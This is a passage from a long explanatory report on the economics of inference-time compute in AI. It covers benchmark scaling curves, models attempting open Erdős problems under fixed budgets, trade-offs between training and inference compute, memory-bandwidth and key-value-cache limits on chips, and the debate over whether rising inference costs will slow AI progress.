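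The curves flatten at very different points. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the limit. All six models were flat by 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, but all six were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench. On HLE without feedback, five of the six flattened between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened before the newer ones.

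The institute also had data from two hacking tests with a partly different set of models. On 71 short exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a network, and three of five models were still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens. Of the two that had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably too weak to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

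Newer models improved mostly by solving more tasks more reliably. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of six benchmarks. A test with a low token limit can therefore hide much of the progress between generations. Better models also don't necessarily reduce the demand for compute, because they can make good use of compute that older models would have wasted.

The study also shows that repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. On HLE, a single run with 5 million tokens succeeded 42% of the time. With ten independent runs at that rate, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time, but splitting the same 5 million tokens among ten runs produced a correct answer on only 61% of questions. Shorter runs are less likely to succeed, which explains some of the gap, but ten independent runs with even a 30% chance each would reach 97%. In the runs with feedback,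 61% of failed runs on TerminalBench and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving the same answer, even though it had been told its previous answers were wrong.

Ten short runs helped much less on FrontierMath, raising the success rate from 63% to 65%. Three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, presumably because a tenth of the tokens was too few to finish a hard problem.

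Many of these gains depend on a perfect checker, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model couldn't tell which. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On HLE, answering repeatedly added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, and only 9 without that feedback. Programmers and mathematicians can often get such feedback from tests or from Lean, but a doctor asking about a patient has no such check.

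### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

Most reports of AI solving open problems leave out the failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* mentions a database of attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1 to 2% succeeded. Leaving out failures also makes costs look lower, because a figure of a few hundred dollars per solved problem doesn't include the money spent on problems that weren't solved.

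Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that fixes the problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were important, difficult and still open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of compute and 72 hours, and had to write the full proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. One solution took $218 of compute and 15 hours, and the other took $247 and 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

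Lean makes the results easy to trust, but writing a proof in it can be harder than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, its written proof was 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of an advanced result that human readers already accept. Models in this test may therefore have found arguments that they couldn't write out in Lean within their budget.

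Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets or different software. The results below include the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts. If the successes had been spread randomly, they would have covered about 13 different problems instead of 5. Ten of the 14 were on two problems that Astra solved every time, so one attempt at each would have been enough. Extra attempts helped only on problems 1, 548 and 571, which Astra could solve but not reliably.

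All of the attempts together cost over $220,000. The original run seems to have cost about $37,000, based on Adamczewski and Bloom's later calculation that the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI gives a lower figure of roughly $20,000 because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the run at an older model's prices. At the original run's budget, Astra also disproved problem 1, for $405, although Epoch AI rightly left this out of the official score. Spending about six times as much raised the number of solved problems from three to five. The later attempts did not follow a fixed plan, so a better allocation might have achieved more.

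A newer model soon made much faster progress. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from an internal OpenAI model, whose results OpenAI released on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had given this model about 4,000 problems. The model used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

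If these figures are right, better training achieved more than dozens of extra attempts with Astra. But the average covers only successful results, and OpenAI did not publish the compute for individual problems. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model. Anyone can check the Lean proofs, but the proofs don't show how much computation it took to find them.

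### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can reach the same performance with a well-trained model that answers briefly or with a less trained one that works longer on each question. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the exchange rate from several techniques, including repeated attempts, tree search and chain of thought:

| Type of task | More inference compute | Training compute saved |
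|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that a computer can check cheaply | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

These estimates predate reasoning models, and some rest on a single system. Ruiloba Portilla revisited the question in August 2026 to see whether inference-time scaling would undermine MIRI's proposed legal limits on training compute. He found that models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

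Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but 1.6 million is only 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The ratio also compares tokens rather than compute. When texts are short, compute per token is proportional to model size, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. This correction is rough because real models often depart from that rule, but it makes the exchange look considerably better than the token counts do.

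Another weakness of the comparison is that it uses the best models in each group, which differ in age, data and methods as well as in training compute. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are easier to compare because they came out on the same day. The larger one used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier benchmark. A small model that gains less from each extra token can't catch up by writing more, so inference compute is probably least effective as a substitute for training compute on tasks far beyond the smaller model's ability.

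For the same reason, the exchange has a limit. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says it often works over only a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every period, but on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising.

Whether using less compute in training and more at inference saves compute overall depends on how many questions people will ask, since training happens once and inference happens for every answer. Suppose one model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and answers in 1,000 tokens, and another takes 10^24 FLOP but needs 14 times as many tokens. If model sizes follow the 20-token rule, the smaller model saves 9×10^24 FLOP in training and uses about 2×10^15 more on every answer. The saving is gone after about 4.4 billion answers. A service with 300 million users who each ask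 one question a day would reach that total in 15 days, while a research group with a million hard questions would stay far below it.

Companies with many customers therefore train smaller models for longer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a developer expecting to process 2 trillion tokens at inference could replace a 13-billion-parameter model with an equally good 7-billion-parameter one and save 17% of total compute, despite the longer training. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the 20-token rule.

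A developer can also use expensive inference to train its next model. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of inference-time scaling depend on whether developers use it mainly to serve customers or as part of training. In training, a model works on hard problems for a long time, the developer keeps the solutions that pass a check, and a new model learns to reach them more directly. The developer then pays for the long search once instead of for every customer. Ruiloba Portilla argues that falling inference prices have made this practical, but public data can't show how much the leading developers gain from it.

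## How memory and bandwidth limit inference on a chip

Inference-time scaling is only useful if chips can generate tokens quickly and cheaply. Memory usually limits this more than arithmetic does, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for every token.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each parameter for all of them. Arithmetic speed usually limits this phase. In the second phase, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the chip needs the parameters again at every step. An H100's main on-chip cache holds only 50 MB, so the chip has to read nearly all the parameters from HBM each time.

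Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. It sets a ceiling on how fast one user can receive an answer:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of active parameters}}$$

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in many models is all of them. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 GB. An H100's memory delivers 3.35 TB per second, so reading all the parameters takes 21 milliseconds. The chip has to do this for each token it generates, so one user can get at most about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take only 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. At those rates, the chip could process a 1,000-token prompt in less than a tenth of a second but would need 21 seconds to write an answer of the same length.

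Real models show a similar gap. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, reports that the open-weight model Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimates that a cloud company serving the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 efficiently on H200s would spend about 13 times as much on an output token as on an input token. Crusoe, the company in its example, charged four times as much for an output token as for an input token.

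Newer chips have made the imbalance worse. The speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson of Google in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). They also found that a gigabyte of HBM cost about 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, whereas ordinary memory had been getting cheaper until prices surged in 2026.

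### Serving many users at once

A company can put the idle arithmetic units to work by serving many users in a batch. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it to calculate the next token for everyone. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, an analysis for Epoch AI, gives the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters:

$$b^{*} = \frac{p\,C}{2B}$$

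Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, C is the chip's speed in FLOP per second and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For an H100 with 8-bit numbers, b* is about 300. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens would cost $11.60 with one user and about 4 cents with 300 users, and in this simple model each user would still get tokens at the same speed. Beyond 300, every additional user slows down all the others without making tokens cheaper.

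On real servers, larger batches slow each user's answer well before that point, because every user adds data that the chips have to read and exchange. In an example from *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), speeding up each user's answer from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, so each token took about 30 times as much GPU time.

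AI companies offer this trade-off to customers. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that was about 2.5 times as fast and cost 6 to 12 times as much. Patel and colleagues explain that smaller batches are enough to produce the difference, although some users assumed that the mode ran on new chips.

### The key-value cache

A language model generates each new token based on the earlier ones. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a "key" and a "value". It uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to take information from them. The server stores both in the key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step.

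Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) of size 128, and stores the cache in 2-byte numbers. Each token then takes up

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A request with 100,000 tokens needs 33 GB, nearly half as much as the model itself. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which leaves 570 GB after loading the parameters. That is enough for 17 such requests, or for about 1,700 requests of 1,000 tokens.

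| Length of each request | Requests that fit | Highest speed per user | Highest output of the server | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | about 1,700 | 43 tokens/s | 73,000 tokens/s | $0.06 |
| 100,000 tokens | 17 | 43 tokens/s | 730 tokens/s | $6.10 |

The speeds in the table assume full use of the memory bandwidth, and the costs assume $2 per chip-hour. The server reads almost its entire memory for every token whether requests are short or long, so each user gets the same speed. But with long requests it serves a hundredth as many users.

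Batching can't fix this, because requests in a batch share the parameters but each has its own cache. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, reading the caches takes more memory bandwidth than reading the parameters once a batch has more than 7 requests of 100,000 tokens each. The cache reads alone then cost $6.06 per million output tokens.

Long requests have become common. A reasoning model adds its own chain of thought to the cache, so each token it writes makes the next one slightly slower and leaves less memory for other users. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, concludes that reasoning models are making inference even more dependent on memory bandwidth. Coding agents also reread files, error messages and their own earlier work. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a benchmark, built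 from real coding sessions, in which the median request has 140,000 input tokens. The cache for such a request would take up 46 GB in the example above.

Most of an agent's input is the same from one request to the next, so the server can keep the cache and process only what is new. In the median request of this benchmark, it could reuse the cache for up to 99% of the input. To do so, the server has to store the cache while the agent runs its tools. When HBM fills up, the server moves the cache to its ordinary memory and then to disk, which are larger but slower.

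### Using more chips for one answer

Splitting the 70 GB model across eight H100s gives it eight times the bandwidth and raises the ceiling for one user from 48 to about 380 tokens a second. As in training, however, the chips have to exchange results after each matrix multiplication, about 320 times per token in a model with 80 layers. According to Erdil, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, however little data it carries. The exchanges therefore add over 2 milliseconds to every token, almost as much as the 2.6 milliseconds each chip needs to read its share of the parameters.

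Adding chips shortens the time spent reading from memory but lengthens the exchanges between chips, so eventually adding more slows the answer. In Erdil's full model, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s, even if cost doesn't matter. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of this work, adds a rule of thumb that speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would make short requests just 26% faster. Bandwidth is thus the main limit on serving people cheaply, while delays between and within chips matter more for serving one person very fast.

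Tests on newer hardware support this. Shan and colleagues calculate from memory bandwidth alone that eight B200s could generate at most 3,047 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5, a large open-weight model, with 4-bit numbers, or about 1,520 with 8-bit numbers. The best conventional software reached 136 tokens a second with 8-bit numbers. TileRT reached 494 by running the whole model as one continuous GPU program instead of starting thousands of small ones in turn. Much of the delay was therefore in software, though TileRT works with only a few models and serves one request at a time.

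### Reducing the data that each token needs

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but reads only about 42 GB per token with 8-bit numbers. The saving is largest for a single user, because different users' tokens need different experts. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token and chooses evenly among them, a batch of b tokens needs a fraction

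$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{32}\right)^{b}$$

of the experts. That is 3% for one token, 64% for 32 tokens and 96% for 100. The server also has to keep every expert in memory, and GLM-5's parameters alone would overfill eight H100s.

Companies therefore spread the experts over many chips, which works best when the links between them are fast. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack, which links 72 of them, produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary system. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage disappeared because the batches were small enough for a single eight-GPU server.

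Changing how a model stores keys and values can shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version and needs about 60 KB per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2. But it does several times more arithmetic when attending to earlier text. Erdil finds that this arithmetic can become the main limit at around 10,000 tokens of context.

Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, goes further. About three quarters of its attention layers (the layers that use information from earlier text) appear to keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing list. Such summaries tend to preserve less detail from far back in the text, which is probably why the remaining layers still store every token. The summaries are also harder to reuse between requests. A server can cut an ordinary cache at any token, but it can't recover an earlier state from a summary, so it has to save copies as it processes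 the text. SemiAnalysis points out that because of these copies, the memory a server needs still grows with the length of the text.

Lower precision makes every parameter smaller, so storing the 70-billion-parameter model in 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers would double the bandwidth ceiling from 48 to 96 tokens a second. In practice, fixed delays reduce the gain. In one of Erdil's comparisons, going from 16-bit to 4-bit parameters raised the speed only from 83 to 122 tokens a second, but cut the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens. Rounding can also make answers worse. Patel and colleagues found only a very small loss when DeepSeek R1 went from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, but they tested the model on school-level mathematics problems that are too easy to reveal much.

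### Drafting tokens with a small model

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, much as it processes a prompt. The large model therefore reads its parameters once for several tokens. It keeps each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely both models were to choose it. At the first rejection, it picks a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. Under this rule, the text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

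If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, each round produces an average of

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With an acceptance rate of 80% and five drafted tokens, that is 3.4. If the small model takes a ninth as long per token as the large one, the whole process is about twice as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90% in the Llama family and estimates that drafting would double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at slightly higher cost.

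Some newer models draft their own tokens with a few extra parameters, which avoids running a second model. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, this method lowered the cost of running DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. The benefit is smaller in large batches, where the chip has little spare computing capacity for checking drafts. It is also smaller in mixture-of-experts models, because the drafted tokens may need different experts.

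### Separate chips for the two phases

When the same chips handle both prefill and decode, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Leading AI companies therefore run the two phases on separate groups of chips and tune each group for its phase. They then have to move the cache from one group to the other. At 50 GB per second, a typical speed for one network link, moving the 33 GB cache from the example would take about two thirds of a second, though using several links at once can shorten this. Companies also have to guess how many chips each phase will need.

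A company that runs decode on a separate group of chips can use a different kind of chip for it. Cerebras and Groq built chips around SRAM, the very fast memory on the processor itself. Cerebras' chip is the size of a wafer and has 21,000 TB per second of memory bandwidth, over 6,000 times as much as an H100, but only 44 GB of SRAM. Ma and Patterson argue that SRAM alone isn't enough, since language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory.

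Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips alongside its GPUs. Each rack has 256 chips with 128 GB of SRAM between them, and a compiler plans every data transfer in advance to avoid delays. Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 3,431 tokens a second on a rack running Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of input. Gemma is small enough to fit in one rack, but GLM-5 would need six for its parameters alone at 8-bit precision. Nvidia suggests leaving part of the work to GPUs for larger models, and its speeds for a 2-trillion-parameter model are projections.

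Shan and colleagues think that many companies will prefer to run faster software on the GPUs they already have. GPUs can switch between prefill, ordinary decode and fast decode from hour to hour, whereas specialised chips may sit idle if few customers pay for speed. However, chips that use SRAM instead of HBM would be easier to supply while HBM is scarce.

Flash memory could also reduce the need for HBM. SanDisk has proposed stacking flash like HBM, and Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as HBM4 at the same bandwidth. Flash wears out when rewritten often, so it could store the parameters but not a cache that changes with every token.

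### What inference can do that training can't

Unlike the chips in a training run, copies of a model that serve different users don't need to communicate, so a company can put them wherever it finds electricity, including sites too small for a large training run. Sending an answer from a distant data center might add a tenth of a second, which hardly matters if the answer takes 20 seconds to write.

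Older chips can also remain useful. In Erdil's model, Nvidia's V100 from 2017 can serve Llama 3 70B at up to 105 tokens a second, about two thirds of the H100's top speed, though this takes 102 V100s compared with 24 H100s. But old chips are a poor choice for the largest models. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many DeepSeek R1 tokens per dollar as H100s at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. Some of that advantage comes from running the Blackwell chips with 4-bit numbers.

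A long chain of thought is much harder to speed up, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 152 tokens a second, a million tokens of reasoning take almost two hours. A company with a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred such chains at once, but each would still take almost two hours.

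## Whether the cost of inference will slow AI progress

A company can get better answers by using more inference, but it has to pay for the extra computation with every answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks AI progress will slow appreciably from 2027 because it now depends so heavily on this spending.

### Ord's argument

Ord starts from the claim that reinforcement learning (RL) gives poor returns on compute. *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's graphs for o1 that 100 times more inference raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference, so RL needs roughly 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. This estimate fits a later OpenAI graph, in which scores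 on a similar test rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord attributes the inefficiency to how little information RL gives a model to learn from. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the run. In RL on tasks that a computer can check, the model learns only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. An attempt took over 10,000 tokens in the o1 era and might take a million for an agent. Ord admits that this comparison could mislead, because developers can score partial success and because knowing whether a proof worked may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

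Scaling up RL was still cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. If a developer raises RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, its total training cost rises by only 9%. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggests that the company used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total training cost by 5.5.

The next step in the argument is that most of the gain from RL comes through longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that he assumes Anthropic trained it from. He separated the improvement at equal answer length from the further improvement when Sonnet 3.7 wrote more:

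| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This comparison covers only one pair of models. The last column shows how much of the gain a customer has to pay for on every use. RL contributed to that part of the gain too, because it taught the model to use long answers well.

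On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens, so each cost about 30 times as much. Having more users spreads out the cost of training but doesn't reduce the cost of each answer. If further progress requires multiplying that cost repeatedly, answers will eventually cost more than they are worth.

Inference costs may be some way from slowing AI progress. Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so it could spend several times as much on producing answers before it lost money on them.

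The argument also assumes that developers can't go back to larger pre-training runs. Ord points out that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as its predecessor and that OpenAI soon retired it. One disappointing model is weak evidence against larger runs, especially since developers are still building data centers that could train much larger models. Ord is unsure whether pre-training has stopped growing or only slowed.

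### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL works largely by making longer answers useful, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The o1 graphs have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's later preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a version of the graphs with relative compute numbers, which confirm that both cover a 100-fold range.

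Epoch AI's other objection, that RL methods have probably improved since o1, is harder to answer. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a better method gained more than twice as many points per tenfold increase in compute. If frontier models improved as much, RL would give about the same return as inference. Ord has also become slightly less pessimistic about RL. In October 2025, he expected at most one more cheap jump in reasoning ability, while the preprint allows for "another jump or two".

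Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, because smaller models catch up with older large ones, developers teach models to reason more concisely, and software and chips improve. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

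At these rates, an AI that can do a job but costs 30 times too much would become affordable in a year and a half to two years. Any one capability is therefore too expensive only temporarily, but the next may also be too expensive when it first appears. Epoch AI and Ord disagree more about how much this wait matters than about whether the newest abilities are expensive.

### Larger tasks or more compute for the same work

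Rising inference costs are not necessarily a sign of trouble. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models may use more compute because they are doing jobs that would also take a person longer, or because they use more compute for each hour of human work they replace. The numbers below are invented and assume that human labor costs $120 an hour.

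| | Time a person needs | Person's cost | AI's cost | AI's share of person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $12 | 10% |
| New model A | 4 hours | $480 | $48 | 10% |
| New model B | 4 hours | $480 | $480 | 100% |

Both new models cost more per task than the old one, but model A still costs a tenth as much as a person. If the developer repeats the same step, a 16-hour task that a person would do for $1,920 will cost $192 with model A's successor and $19,200 with model B's. Ord's limit applies only to progress like model B's.

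Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly like model A's. He thinks the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were partly an exception, because they relied on much more compute relative to human effort. But his graphs use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction without testing it.

The best available test uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divided the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for the task. At its cheapest point, each agent cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Agents with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, which suggests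 that some progress was like model B's.

Ord calls this moderate evidence. It covers only a few models, and he suspects that METR's early price estimates made OpenAI's models look several times too expensive. Grok 4's lowest rate was $0.40 an hour, the same as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so newer models don't always cost more per hour of work. Results from McFadyen and colleagues also support Greenblatt's view, since newer models solved more tasks within the same token limits.

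### What happened to prices

Price studies give very different answers because they hold different things constant. In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score. It fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). But if a token costs a tenth as much and a new model uses 20 times as many tokens to answer a question, the answer costs twice as much. Epoch AI now considers the study poor evidence on this question, partly because it didn't account for reasoning models.

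Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, was also about 5-fold, but it rests on so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

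Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times more of it, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

The two trends together show how much slower progress would be for a customer who can't spend more each year. Suppose the cost of the best available performance rises by a factor g every year, and the cost of any fixed level falls by a factor f. The customer then gets better models at a fraction

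$$\frac{\ln f}{\ln f + \ln g}$$

of the speed at the frontier. With f between 5 and 10 and g between 3 and 18, this is 36 to 68%. The customer's wait for each new level grows every year, as Ord predicts, but what the same money buys still keeps improving. The formula is crude because it assumes that costs fall equally fast at every level. In fact, Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of about 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

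Gundlach and colleagues also directly measured progress at constant cost, using models that offered the best performance for their price. Holding cost constant reduced the rate of progress by almost half on GPQA Diamond, but only by about 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. Not all of this reduction supports Ord's argument, because the cost includes the price of larger models as well as longer answers.

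Zhu's own estimate is much lower, a fall of about 40% a year in the price per token for models of equal quality between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu combined many benchmark scores into one measure of capability and fitted the equation

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \delta_t$$

to each listed model's price. Here p is the price per token, θ is capability, β is how much more a better model costs, and δ_t is the price level in month t after allowing for capability. The average listed price rose slightly, so the whole fall came from new models that were better but no cheaper. Different ways of handling errors in the capability measure give falls of between 29 and 59% a year. Zhu's main estimate shows no fall at all from January to July 2026, though seven months is too short to show that the trend has ended.

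Zhu's figure is lower than the others partly because it averages over all listed models, while Gundlach and colleagues' headline estimate uses only models that offered the best performance for their price. Zhu's equation also values an improvement in performance by the price difference between better and worse models on the market. If a much better model costs only a little more than a weak one, a large improvement counts as a small fall in price. A customer who previously needed the most expensive model to get that performance would have seen a much larger fall.

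Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, the measure closest to what customers care about, but the data show neither a rise nor a fall. Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. Zhu has since withdrawn the per-task result, which appeared in the paper's first version. Another Epoch AI study, by Emberson and Roodman, found that the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance on tasks fell by a factor of about 13 each year from 2023. Zhu's per-task data cover too few of the same models to test this.

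| What the study measures | Change per year | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token at a given score (Cottier and colleagues) | 9- to 900-fold fall | Number of tokens per answer |
| Cost of a given benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold fall | Work unlike the benchmarks |
| Cost of running the best model (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3- to 18-fold rise | Later price falls for the same result |
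| Price per token at equal quality (Zhu) | About 40% fall | Number of tokens per answer, discounts |
| Price per task at equal quality (Zhu) | No clear change | Changes in a model's token use |

These are all prices, which can fall because companies accept lower profits. To estimate the technical part, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can compete to run, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices still fell about threefold a year. That is probably the best estimate of how much better methods alone would reduce the cost of inference, although the uncertainty is wide.

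### When an agent is cheaper than a person

A customer has to pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the results. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v and the chance of success is p, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{a + v}{p}$$

This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Repeated attempts often fail on the same tasks, so a customer may instead let the agent try once and give failed tasks to a person. Either way, the agent saves money if a + v is less than p times the person's cost.

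The example below uses Ord's figures for OpenAI's models in 2025, with a 50% chance of success and a person who costs $120 an hour. The 15 minutes of checking is invented.

| | GPT-5, 45-minute task | GPT-5, 2-hour task | o3, 1.5-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per attempt | $10 | $240 | $525 |
| Checking per attempt | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Cost per success | $80 | $540 | $1,110 |
| Person's cost | $90 | $240 | $180 |
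| Cost per success if compute gets 5 times cheaper | $64 | $156 | $270 |

GPT-5 is slightly cheaper than a person on the short task and more than twice as expensive on the long one. If prices fell for a year at the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range, GPT-5 would become cheaper than a person on the long task too, but o3 would take longer. These results support Ord's claim that a model's time horizon can initially exceed the task length at which it is economical, and Epoch AI's claim that this gap can close within a year or two. If METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models were too high, the initial gap was smaller.

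On the short task, cheaper compute hardly helps because checking the agent's work costs three times as much as running the agent. Better reliability would help far more. If GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time at the same price, each success would cost about $44 instead of $80.

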